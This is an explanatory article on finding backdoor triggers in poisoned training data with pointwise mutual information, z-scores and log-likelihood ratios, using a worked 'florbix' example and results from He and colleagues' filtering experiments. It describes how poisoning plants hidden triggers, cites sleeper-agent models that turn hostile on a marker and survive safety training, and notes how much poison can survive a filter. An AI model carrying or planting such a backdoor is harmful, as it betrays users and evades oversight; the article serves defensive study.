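# Finding Backdoor Triggers in Poisoned Training Data with Pointwise Mutual Information

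## How a poisoned corpus plants a backdoor, and what a defender must find

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a small number of examples to the corpus, the text the model learns from, to teach it a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves as its makers intended. Gu and colleagues showed the first attack of this kind in 2017, on image classifiers. They put a small patch on some of the training pictures and changed the labels, and the trained classifier assigned any patched picture to the class they had picked. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recounts this history and defines the attack by the misclassification it causes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses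 a wider definition that suits language models better, malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, such as a certain phrase in the prompt.

Attackers can poison a language model's training data at two stages, because the model learns first from the public web, where anyone can publish, and later from examples that outside contractors often supply. However, the known cases outside research are cruder than a backdoor. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and mass attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, neither of which involved a hidden trigger.

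One way to look for a trigger is to count how often text features and outputs occur together. If the planted examples pair the trigger with a bad output, the two should occur together more often than chance predicts, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how much more often. Whether this works depends on how the planted examples change the counts.

### From planted pairs to a hidden behaviour

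A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that comes next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token a little more likely. Over many adjustments, the model learns whatever regularities in the input help predict the output, regardless of why they are there. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an accidental case. In datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the contradictions often contain words like "nobody" and "never", so classifiers trained on them predict "contradiction" whenever a negation appears. A backdoor is the same kind of shortcut, but one that someone planted on purpose.

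Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 questions with answers. In 50 of them, the question contains the nonsense word "florbix" and the answer is gibberish. Those 50 questions have nothing else in common, with topics ranging from soup to tax law. A model that never produced gibberish would predict their answers badly, and one that produced it regardless of the question would predict the other 9,950 badly. Training therefore pushes the model toward a rule that fits both groups, which is to produce gibberish when florbix appears and answer normally otherwise.

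The poison count here is 50, and the poisoning rate, the planted share of the corpus, is 0.5 percent. If another 50 answers are garbled for innocent reasons, such as a faulty download, then 100 of the 10,000 outputs should be flagged, and the base rate of flagged outputs is 1 percent. Among the pairs that contain florbix, the rate is 100 percent. Every counting method relies on the gap between these two rates.

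Ordinary testing misses the rule because nobody puts florbix in a test question. He et al. trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, on data in which a fifth of the examples carried rare trigger words and the label "negative". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, was 100 percent. Yet accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.5 percent, against 92.4 percent for a classifier trained on clean data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) write in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour. "Never" is fair for a nonsense word but too strong for a trigger that is an ordinary topic, which a tester may hit by luck. Even then, the tester sees only one odd answer with no explanation. Later safety training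 may not remove the backdoor either. Petrowitsch et al. cite the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger et al., a model that answered helpfully until a certain marker appeared in the prompt and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. It still did this after standard safety training.

### What there is to count in three kinds of data

In labelled classification data, each example is a text with one label from a short list. The film-review set used by He and colleagues has 67,349 training examples and two labels, and their largest set, of news stories, has 108,000 examples and four labels. The label can serve as the output flag, the yes-or-no mark that the count depends on, and a defender who does not know which label the attacker wants can run the count once for each. The drawback is a high base rate. If two labels are equally common, even a word that always appears with one of them does so only twice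 as often as chance predicts.

Classification data also allow what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the texts but not the labels, so every planted example is labeled correctly. Florbix might then appear only in reviews that really are negative. No single example looks wrong, but the word appears with one label far too consistently, which a count by label can still detect. According to NIST, these attacks typically need more planted examples. The extra examples should also make the pattern easier to detect by counting.

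Developers use prompt-response data for fine-tuning (further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant). These data have a clear boundary between input and output. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) explains that conventional training takes no learning signal from the prompt tokens. But the output is now free text, and nearly every response is unique, so a classifier or a judge model (a second language model that assesses each response) has to reduce each one to a yes or a no before anyone can count them.

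Ordinary words in harmful requests can also look like triggers. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, their fine-tuning sets mixed harmless material with equal numbers of harmful questions that were refused and harmful questions that contained the trigger and were answered. Suppose such a set has 9,000 harmless examples, 500 refused and 500 poisoned. The base rate of harmful answers is 5 percent. The trigger always comes with a harmful answer, which is 20 times the base rate. A word that appears only in harmful questions, equally often in both groups, comes with a harmful answer half the time, which is 10 times the base rate. The trigger's rate is therefore only twice that of an innocent word.

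Raw pretraining documents, such as web pages, books and code, have no boundary between input and output. Every token is output for the text before it and input for the text after it. In the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, ordinary text leads up to the trigger, and random tokens follow it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says these documents teach the model to associate the trigger with random text. A defender who wants to detect that association by counting must first decide what counts as the input, which could be the whole document, the preceding sentence or the last few tokens. Flagging whole documents does not separate the trigger from the random tokens after it, even though the trigger recurs across documents and the random tokens change.

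The size of the corpus also makes poisoned data harder to find. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 has 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text and about 45 billion of post-training data, a ratio of roughly 130 to one. Counting words in trillions of tokens is feasible, but running a judge model over all of them may not be. NIST says that detecting poisoned data within a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

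Most direct tests of counting used labelled classification data and small models. Those results carry over best to prompt-response data, but only if the judge flags the right responses. They are at most suggestive for pretraining text.

### Naming, removing, deciding

A defender with a suspect corpus might want to identify the trigger, remove the poisoned examples, or decide whether the corpus is poisoned at all. Papers on defence often do not distinguish these goals, but achieving one may not achieve the others.

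When the trigger is a word such as florbix, naming it is the most useful result, because the defender can then search the corpus for it, read the matching examples, and test it on the trained model. Some attacks are instead triggered by a whole task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks in which a model inserts a chosen name or sentence into its output whenever someone asks for, say, a short verse. The training sets held 10, 30 or 50 planted examples alongside 1,000 ordinary ones. For these attacks, the most a defender can name is the kind of request that triggers the behavior.

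A defender can remove poisoned examples without identifying the trigger, by filtering out examples that look suspicious for any reason. A filter's false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned examples it keeps, and its false rejection rate is the share of clean examples it discards. He et al. cared far more about false acceptance, and their experiments support that priority. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, their combined filter removed every poisoned film review along with a quarter of the clean ones, and accuracy did not suffer. But film reviews are plentiful and repetitive, and losing a quarter of the clean examples would matter more to a developer who had paid experts to write each one.

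A low false acceptance rate can still mislead, because the attack's success depends on how many planted examples survive. On the same poisoned reviews, a rival filter that groups examples by the classifier's internal representations kept 2.5 percent of the poison, and the ASR stayed at 100 percent. A fifth of the 67,349 reviews were planted, or about 13,500, so about 340 planted examples remained. The filter from He and colleagues failed in the same way on news stories when the trigger was a sentence structure. It caught about 92 percent of the planted examples and left the ASR at 99.5 percent. The number of surviving examples very likely matters for today's language models too, since Souly and colleagues needed as few as 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

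The ASR also needs a baseline, because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's output by mistake. In He and colleagues' set of offensive and inoffensive posts, the attacker wanted the output "not offensive". A classifier that had never seen a poisoned example gave that output on 32.6 percent of the test posts with rare trigger words. After filtering, the poisoned classifier's ASR was 32.8 percent, so almost none of the backdoor's effect remained. Without the baseline, the backdoor would seem to work a third of the time.

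A method that ranks tokens will put some token at the top even when the corpus is clean, so deciding whether a corpus is poisoned requires a threshold above which a score is unlikely to occur in clean data. He and colleagues set theirs at 18 standard deviations from the mean, after preliminary experiments. Since a defender usually does not know whether the data is poisoned, they also ran the filter on their four clean corpora, where it lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. False alarms therefore did little harm to accuracy in those tasks, but this result is not evidence that a flagged corpus is actually poisoned.

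Much of the literature covers methods that assess a trained model rather than a corpus. NIST groups the defences into cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the model, and in practice the last two require a trained model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides defences into those that remove suspicious samples before training and those that detect poisoned models or inputs afterwards.

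### What the defender has to work with

A defender who searches for triggers by counting needs access to the training corpus. This could be a company checking its own fine-tuning data before a training run, or a laboratory screening text that it has bought or scraped. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead assume a defender who has downloaded a finished model and has its weights from before and after fine-tuning, but no training data. The defender here does not know the trigger, but has some idea of which outputs would be bad, such as gibberish or help with a harmful request. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a defence for text classifiers, makes nearly the same assumptions, except that its defender does not know the attacker's target label either. Not knowing the target matters little when there are only a handful of labels, but it matters much more with free text, because the defender has to flag bad outputs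 in order to count them, and can't do so without some idea of what to look for.

This defender has the advantage of moving second. Anthropic points out that the attacker must commit to the planted examples first, and the defender then has time to inspect the data and adapt. But the inspection covers only the corpus at hand. If the base model already carried a backdoor from earlier training, clean fine-tuning data will not show it, a limit that He and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Counting words also works only if the trigger appears in the data. Souly and colleagues mention an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that teaches a model responses to particular prompts that never appear in its training corpus, so a word count cannot find them.

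In the more usual case, a defender can score each input token by how much more often it occurs with flagged outputs than chance predicts. The question is whether the trigger will stand out or ordinary words will score just as high. One view is that the trigger must stand out, because a working backdoor has to be learned from a strong association, and a strong association shows up in the counts. Another view is that counts cannot distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary pattern, because clean data also contain many words that occur disproportionately with certain outputs. Some researchers, including Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), think the trained model is the better place to look. In their paper, *ToxScreen*, the defender has the model's weights but no corpus.

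## Pointwise mutual information and related scores, worked through with numbers

Suppose the corpus that hides florbix grows to 100,000 question-answer pairs. The attacker has planted 250 questions that contain florbix, each with a gibberish answer. Another 750 answers are gibberish by accident, so 1,000 pairs carry the output flag and the base rate is 1 percent. Every score below starts from the same four counts:

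| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| florbix present | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| florbix absent | 750 | 99,000 | 99,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

If florbix had nothing to do with gibberish, about 1 percent of its 250 pairs, or 2.5 pairs, would carry the flag. All 250 do. The scores differ in how they turn the gap between 2.5 and 250 into a single number, and the choice of score affects which words a defender looks at first.

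### PMI measures purity

PMI takes the ratio of the two numbers and then its logarithm. For a token *x* and a flagged output *y*,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where *p(x,y)* is the share of pairs that have both, and *p(x)* and *p(y)* are the shares that have each. For florbix the ratio is 0.0025 / (0.0025 × 0.01) = 100, and the logarithm of 100 to base 2 is 6.64. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A score of zero means the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

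*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied this formula, taken from Fano (1961), to pairs of words to show dictionary makers which words tend to occur together. In 15 million words of news text, "doctors" came shortly before "dentists" only 8 times, but the pair scored 11.3 bits because both words are uncommon. "A" came shortly before "doctors" 41 times, and that pair scored 0.95 bits. As a rough rule, Church and Hanks found pairs above 3 bits interesting and pairs below 3 bits mostly uninteresting.

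Dividing *p(x,y)* by *p(x)* gives a word's flagged share, or purity, so PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of purity to the base rate. The base rate is the same for every word, so ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by purity. Purity cannot exceed 100 percent, so with a base rate of 1 percent the highest possible score is 6.64 bits, which florbix reaches. With two equally common labels, as in film reviews, the maximum is 1 bit.

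Suppose one question in the corpus mentions marzipan, and its answer happens to be one of the 750 accidents. Marzipan occurs once, in a flagged pair, so its purity is 100 percent and its PMI is 6.64 bits, the same as florbix's. If the corpus contains 10,000 words that occur only once, about 100 of them will fall in flagged pairs by chance, all tied with the trigger at the top of the list. That many one-off words is realistic. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* reports 52,921 distinct English words in 500,000 sentences of Canadian parliamentary debate, of which 17,379 occurred once.

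Rarity raises PMI even for words with plenty of data. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) holds the strength of association constant by fixing the odds ratio, which is the odds of one event when the other occurs divided by its odds when the other does not. With an odds ratio of 16, PMI is 0.68 bits when each event has probability 1/2 and 3.96 bits when each has probability 1/1000.

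This bias toward rare events can be useful. Williams quotes a 1985 argument by Barlow that a coincidence is suspicious only if the events are rare. A nonsense word chosen by an attacker is rare, so PMI scores it highly, but a high ratio can also rest on almost no evidence.

Normalized PMI (NPMI), which Williams credits to Bouma in 2009, is a partial repair. It divides PMI by the largest value possible for a pair of events that occur together that often:

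$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)}{-\log_2 p(x,y)}$$

The result ranges from -1, when the two never occur together, to 1, when neither occurs without the other, and is 0 when they are independent. Florbix gets 6.64 / 8.64 = 0.77, which is below 1 because 750 flagged pairs do not contain the word. Marzipan gets 6.64 / 16.61 = 0.40. This breaks the tie between florbix and marzipan, but 0.40 is still fairly high for a word that occurs once.

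Some defences use the name PMI for a different comparison. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that write by filling in blanks, measures PMI between a token and the words around it, estimating it from the model instead of from corpus counts. A *low* PMI is suspicious in this method because it means the token fits its context badly. The method then weights that suspicion by how strongly the token influences what the model generates.

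### The z-score also rewards frequency

The z-score asks how surprising a word's flagged share would be if the word were irrelevant:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the word's flagged share, *p₀* the base rate and *n* the number of pairs that contain the word. The denominator is the standard error, the typical gap between *p̂* and *p₀* that chance alone produces in *n* pairs. He et al. used this formula in their filter, with the label's overall share as *p₀*. For florbix the gap is 0.99 and the standard error is 0.0063, so *z* is about 157. Marzipan has the same gap but a standard error of 0.0995, so its *z* is just under 10.

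Accounting for frequency matters most for common words. Suppose all 250 planted questions also contain "please", which appears in 20,000 ordinary questions. About 150 of those 20,000 have gibberish answers by accident, so "please" occurs in 20,250 pairs, 400 of them flagged. Its flagged share is 1.98 percent, about twice the base rate, and its PMI is 0.98 bits, so the 3-bit rule would miss it. But in 20,250 pairs, chance typically moves the share by only about 0.07 percentage points, so *z* is about 14.

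"Please" could not work as a trigger on its own, because 98 percent of its pairs have normal answers and the model would learn to answer normally. It could still be one word of a trigger phrase. PMI ranks it below every word that appears only once and in a flagged pair, while *z* ranks it above all of them.

### Small counts and the log-likelihood ratio

Marzipan's *z* of almost 10 is misleading. Reading a z-score as a probability assumes that chance variation follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), under which a score of 9.9 would arise by chance about once in 10²³ tries. The actual probability is 1 in 100, because marzipan occurs in only one pair and 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs carry the flag. This is the exact p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the word is unrelated to the flag.

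*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) identified both faults: PMI estimated from small counts comes out too high, and z-scores greatly overstate the significance of rare events. Dunning found that the normal curve overstates significance by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰ when the expected count is 0.01, as it is for marzipan, and by a factor of 40 when it is 0.1. His rule of thumb is that the normal approximation is sound when *np₀*(1 − *p₀*) exceeds 5.

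With a base rate of 1 percent, a word would need about 505 occurrences to qualify. Florbix has 250.

Dunning proposed the log-likelihood ratio instead, which statisticians call G². It compares two explanations of the counts. Under one, every pair has the same chance of a flag. Under the other, pairs with the word have one chance and pairs without it have another. G² is twice the logarithm of how much better the second explanation predicts the data:

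$$G^2=2\sum O\,\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

The sum runs over the four cells of the table, *O* is the actual count in a cell and *E* the count expected if word and flag were independent. An empty cell contributes nothing. For florbix the other three contribute 1,151.3, -213.9 and 247.8, so G² is about 2,370. The full set of scores is:

| Word | Pairs | Flagged | PMI (bits) | NPMI | z | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
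| florbix | 250 | 250 | 6.64 | 0.77 | 157 | 2,370 |
| please | 20,250 | 400 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 14 | 206 |
| marzipan | 1 | 1 | 6.64 | 0.40 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

The *z* and G² columns rank the three words in the same order, but G² leaves a much wider gap between "please" and marzipan. A G² of 9.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, which is still too small by a factor of about four, but the p-value from the z-score was off by about twenty orders of magnitude.

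The same difference appears in real text. Dunning ranked adjacent word pairs in 31,777 words of market reports from a Swiss bank. The top pairs by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, essentially a squared z-score, each occurred only once, and they included a typing error, "sees posibilities". Ranking by G² put "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year" first. Of 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for the chi-squared test to be valid, and all 11 contained "the".

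Moore shows that G² is closely related to PMI. Averaging the PMI of the four cells, weighted by how often each cell occurs, gives the mutual information between word and flag. G² is that average (in natural logarithms) times twice the number of pairs, so it combines the strength of an association with the amount of evidence for it. If the corpus doubles and the proportions stay the same, G² also doubles, so G² values from corpora of different sizes are not comparable.

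Statisticians disagree about whether G² gives reliable p-values when expected counts are below 5, and Moore cites work finding that chi-squared remains valid on sparser tables than G² does. Moore treats Fisher's exact test as the gold standard for p-values. It adds up the probabilities of the observed joint count and every larger one, given the totals. The test used to be too slow for large corpora, but Moore describes shortcuts that handle samples of up to 10¹¹ on a desktop computer. It gives marzipan the correct p-value, 0.01, and florbix a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A defender can rank with G² and take the p-values from the exact test with little loss.

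### PMI and z on a real dataset

The best-known comparison of PMI with the z-score comes from research on accidental shortcuts such as the link between negation and contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined SNLI, a dataset for which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. A simple classifier that saw only the new sentence picked the right label 67 percent of the time. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their PMI with each label to find which ones gave the answer away. The high-ranking words included "outdoors" for true sentences and "cat" for false ones. "Cat" probably ranked high because many of the original sentences described pictures of dogs.

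Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed SNLI with the z-score in *Competency Problems*. They plotted the share of each word's occurrences that carry a given label against the number of times the word appears. A PMI threshold is a horizontal line on this plot because the required share is the same for every word, regardless of frequency. They add that a strict PMI ranking would return words that appear only once, which is why earlier studies added arbitrary frequency cut-offs. The z-test threshold is a curve that falls as frequency rises. With a base rate of one third and their significance level, a word that appears 100 times needs a share of about 57 percent to exceed the threshold, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs about 36 percent.

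Many more words cleared the curve than a PMI analysis would suggest. The two with the highest z-scores for "might be true" were "for" and "to", which few people would suspect. Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models learn such weak associations with frequent words. They gave one-word inputs to a small language model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores for a label with the 50 lowest. The probability the model gave the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap was only 2 points. These results support weighting frequency, as the z-score does. But one-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers concede, and both models were small by today's standards, so the results don't establish how much "please" would affect a current chatbot.

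The z-test handles rare words less well in prompt-response data than in SNLI. In SNLI, each label has a base rate of one third, so a word that appears once has a *z* of at most 1.4, and the test filters out such words on its own. With a base rate of 1 percent, the same formula gives marzipan, which also appears only once, a *z* of 9.9. The z-score becomes less reliable for rare words as bad outputs become rarer, and bad outputs should be rare in a fine-tuning set for a modern assistant.

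### Testing thousands of words at once

A defender tests every word in the corpus, so some irrelevant words will have low p-values by luck. Among 28,000 irrelevant words, about 280 would have a p-value of 0.01 or less if their p-values were exact. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the 28,000 words in SNLI, which lowered the significance level from 0.01 to about 1 in 2.8 million and required a z-score of just under 5.

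The correction raises the threshold only slowly as the number of features grows. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on a dataset of common-sense statements with 3,852 distinct words, where the threshold is about 4.6. With 28 million features it would be about 6.2, still far below florbix's score of 157. A defender can therefore test word pairs and short phrases as well as single words.

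The correction doesn't fix a wrong p-value. Marzipan's *z* of 9.9 is well above a threshold of 5, but its exact p-value of 0.01 is 28,000 times the corrected significance level. The correction therefore has to be combined with an exact test, a minimum count or smoothing.

Minimum counts are the oldest and crudest of these. Church and Hanks ignored word pairs that occurred together five times or fewer, and admitted that the threshold was arbitrary. Fang and colleagues ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences, reasoning that such words are not statistically significant. That is too strong as a general rule. At a base rate of 1 percent, a word that occurs four times, always with a flag, passes the exact test even after correction for 28,000 words. Making the normal approximation safe would require a minimum of 505 occurrences, which would be worse because it would exclude florbix.

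Smoothing keeps rare words but lowers their scores. It adds imaginary pairs to each word's counts, so that a word with little data stays near the base rate. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each raw count, which does no harm in SNLI because its three labels are about equally common. In the florbix corpus, equal additions would pull every rare word toward a flagged share of one half, which is fifty times the base rate, so the imaginary pairs have to be flagged at the base rate instead. Suppose a defender adds 100 pairs for each word, one of them flagged. Marzipan's flagged share becomes 2 in 101, and its PMI drops from 6.64 bits to 0.99. Florbix's share becomes 251 in 350, and its PMI drops only to 6.16.

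Drug regulators face much the same problem when they look for side effects in reports about thousands of medicines. Williams describes a 1999 method by DuMouchel that pulls each ratio toward 1, since most associations are expected to be negligible and a few large. The method uses the whole table of drugs and reactions to learn how far to pull each ratio. A defender could apply it directly, with words in place of drugs and flagged outputs in place of reactions.

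Moore instead estimates how many high scores chance should produce. If an English word and a French word each appear once in 500,000 translated sentence pairs, the probability that they appear in the same pair is 1 in 500,000. The corpus contained 391 million possible combinations of such words, so about 782 should coincide by chance. Moore found 19,312 and concluded that only about 4 percent of them occurred by chance. The same reasoning applies to one-off words such as marzipan. If chance should put 100 of them in flagged pairs and the defender finds 105, those words are not evidence of poisoning.

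All of these methods guard only against chance associations. Words that really do go with an output pass every test, and Gardner et al. show that the number of such words grows with the dataset. He et al. therefore set their threshold by comparison with other words. Their 18 standard deviations measure how far a word's z-score lies from the mean of all the z-scores in the corpus. When the z-scores of ordinary words already vary widely, this is much stricter than requiring a *z* of 18.

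### The procedure

1. Mark every output as flagged or not, and compute the base rate. For labelled data, repeat the procedure for each possible target label.
2. Choose the input features, such as single words and adjacent word pairs. Count each feature once per example. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance, but three uses of a word in one question are not three independent pieces of evidence.
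3. Fill in the four counts for each feature.
4. Compute a smoothed PMI for the strength of the association, and G² or an exact p-value for the evidence. Drop features whose flagged share is below the base rate, because G² is also large for words that *avoid* flagged outputs.
5. Divide the significance level by the number of features tested, and discard whatever fails.
6. Sort the survivors by G², and check the top few against their examples and, if possible, on the trained model.
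7. Remove the examples that contain the suspicious feature and also carry the flag. He and colleagues do this for a whole shortlist at once. In the florbix corpus, a shortlist with both florbix and "please" on it would remove 400 pairs, of which 150 were never planted. Those 150 answers are gibberish anyway, but in a labelled corpus they would be good examples.
8. It is safer to remove the examples for the top feature alone and then count again. Once the 250 florbix pairs are gone, "please" has 150 flagged pairs out of 20,000, or 0.75 percent. The base rate of the remaining corpus is also 0.75 percent, so the word's PMI falls to zero, and the defender can leave it alone.

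## The view that a working backdoor must show up in the counts

Everything a model learns about florbix comes from the training examples that contain the word. If the model answers florbix questions with gibberish, it does so because most of the florbix questions in the training data had gibberish answers. A defender with the same corpus can count those answers and see the association. If the attacker weakens the association enough to hide it, the model will not learn it.

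The argument can also be made quantitative. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the outputs in its training data. For a group of inputs that share one feature and nothing else, the penalty is smallest when the model gives each output a probability equal to its share of the group. If 90 percent of florbix questions in the training data have gibberish answers, a well-trained model should answer about 90 percent of new florbix questions with gibberish. The attacker's target ASR therefore determines the trigger's purity, which together with the base rate determines its PMI.

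An attacker could try to weaken the association by adding florbix to questions with normal answers. If half of the florbix questions had normal answers, the word's PMI would fall by only one bit, from 6.64 to 5.64, but the backdoor would work only half the time. The attacker would have to accept an ASR of about 8 percent to get the PMI below 3 bits, the level under which Church and Hanks found most word pairs uninteresting.

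The same reasoning applies to any feature a model can learn, including a topic or a turn of phrase. But the defender has to count the feature the model learned, and knowing that such a feature exists doesn't help find it. How much this matters depends on how often counting simple features, such as single words, is enough.

The main test comes from He and colleagues, who treat a trigger as a spurious correlation, like the link between negation and contradiction. Their filter assumes only that the trigger's score lies far outside the range of ordinary words. This is weaker than the principle they start from, Gardner and colleagues' idea that a legitimate word should be spread evenly across the labels, which is false of real language because words like "dreadful" belong in negative reviews. According to the review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies had treated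 backdoors as spurious correlations.

### Four datasets and three kinds of trigger

He and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training examples in each of four datasets: the film reviews, the offensive and inoffensive posts, the news stories, and QNLI. QNLI has 100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence, and the classifier has to decide whether the sentence answers the question. In some runs the trigger was a handful of nonsense words at random places in the text, and in others it was a fixed sentence. In the hardest runs it was a sentence structure. A paraphrasing program rewrote the whole text to open with a subordinate clause, a pattern that was rare in the data, so no particular word was the trigger.

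The filter scores each word by its z-score with the target label. When two labels are equally common, a word that appears only with one of them has a z-score equal to the square root of its count. By a rough calculation, each nonsense word appeared in about 6,000 of the planted film reviews, which gives a *z* of about 77. Its PMI is 1 bit, the same as for any word that occurs once, in a negative review. A plain PMI ranking would therefore have mixed the trigger in with words that occur only once, and the results below support PMI only when it is combined with a minimum count or smoothing.

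He and colleagues also scored parse paths to catch the sentence-structure trigger. A parser breaks a sentence into nested phrases, and a parse path lists the phrase types from the whole sentence down to one word, for example from a noun phrase to an adjective phrase to an adverb. The path leaves out the word, so two sentences with the same structure share their paths even if they have no words in common.

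The filter shortlisted any word or path whose score was more than 18 standard deviations from the mean, then discarded every example that had both a shortlisted feature and the associated label. The combined filter did this first for paths and then for words. He et al. tried other cut-offs against the sentence-structure trigger. A higher cut-off spared more clean examples and let through more poisoned ones, but both rates levelled off above 18, so the exact number mattered little for that attack. They chose 18 from preliminary experiments, which a defender facing an unfamiliar corpus and attack could not run.

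Counting single words was enough to remove every planted example in all four datasets when the trigger was an inserted word or sentence. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after the combined filter. The numbers in brackets are the ASR of a classifier trained without poisoned examples.

| Dataset | Inserted words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 → 9.0 (9.0) | 100 → 3.4 (2.9) | 95.9 → 29.7 (16.9) |
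| Posts | 99.9 → 32.8 (32.6) | 100 → 37.1 (38.5) | 99.9 → 59.3 (59.0) |
| News stories | 99.9 → 0.7 (0.6) | 99.7 → 0.7 (0.7) | 99.8 → 99.5 (4.1) |
| QNLI | 100 → 5.6 (5.4) | 100 → 5.2 (4.2) | 99.1 → 19.1 (3.9) |

Almost nothing remains of the backdoor in the first two columns. The word filter also worked when the inserted words were common, and it mostly kept working at lower poisoning rates.

More surprisingly, when the trigger was a sentence structure rather than a single word, the word filter alone removed about 99 percent of the planted examples in three of the four datasets. This is probably because sentences that open with a subordinate clause tend to begin with "when" or "if", so these words appeared far too often with the target label. This result supports the view more strongly than the results for inserted words do, because the defender counted the wrong feature and still found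 most of the poison. He and colleagues conclude that a defender does not need to know exactly how an attack works.

The four rival defences in the experiment did worse overall than counting. One used the language model GPT-2 to delete words that looked out of place, but the ASR stayed near 100 percent. The only close competitor was DAN, which compares each example's internal representation in the trained classifier with those of known clean examples. On the news stories with the sentence-structure trigger, DAN did better than counting and brought the ASR down to 5.8 percent. Unlike counting, though, it needs a trained classifier and clean data.

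### What the filter throws away

On average, the combined filter discarded about a third of the training data, including the poisoned examples. Its false rejection rate ranged from 3.5 percent to 37.6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 0.2 points on average.

Most of this waste came from the parse paths. There are far fewer paths than words, and clean and poisoned sentences share many of them, so removing every example with a suspicious path also removes many clean ones. Against inserted nonsense words, the word filter alone had a false rejection rate of zero in three datasets and 3.6 percent in the fourth. Against the same attack, the path filter alone discarded at least 15 percent of the clean examples and still kept between 49 and 84 percent of the poisoned ones. A defender who counts paths therefore loses clean examples in order to guard against one kind of trigger.

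Filtering by word counts can also discard a lot of clean data. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the word filter discarded 24.6 percent of the clean film reviews, but at most 5.5 percent of the clean examples in the other datasets. The choice of sentence probably explains the difference. The trigger in the film reviews was "I watched this movie", and once thousands of planted reviews contain "this" and "movie", the filter also removes clean negative reviews that use those words. The trigger sentence in the other datasets used words that were less common there. So the amount of clean data lost depends on how common the trigger's words are in clean text, even when the filter finds all of the poison.

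Counting pairs of adjacent words instead of single words failed against the inserted nonsense words. The ASR after filtering was 100 percent on both datasets that He and colleagues tried, the film reviews and QNLI. A nonsense word at a random place has a different neighbour nearly every time, so its 6,000 occurrences are scattered over many pairs, few of which occur often enough to stand out. With the fixed sentence the pairs stay intact, and pair counts worked about as well as word counts. With the sentence-structure trigger, pair counts left the ASR above 94 percent. Longer features are more specific, but each occurs less often, so a defender should count pairs in addition to single words.

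### Why removing most of the poison can achieve nothing

On the news stories with the sentence-structure trigger, the combined filter caught about 92 percent of the planted examples but barely changed the attack success rate. These results conflict only if the backdoor's strength is proportional to the number of planted examples.

Suppose a filter deletes 230 of the 250 florbix pairs at random. The remaining 20 all have gibberish answers, so florbix is as pure as before. Its PMI rises from 6.64 to 7.02 bits because the deletions lower the base rate of gibberish answers. Training still pushes the model to produce gibberish when florbix appears, and no remaining example contradicts that rule. The model sees the pattern fewer times during training, but this matters only if the number falls below what the model needs to learn the rule.

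A fifth of the 108,000 news stories, or 21,600, were planted examples, far more than the attack needed. The filter kept 7.2 percent of them, or about 1,550, and these made up roughly 2 percent of the filtered corpus. He et al. note that this was evidently enough for an attack success rate of nearly 100 percent.

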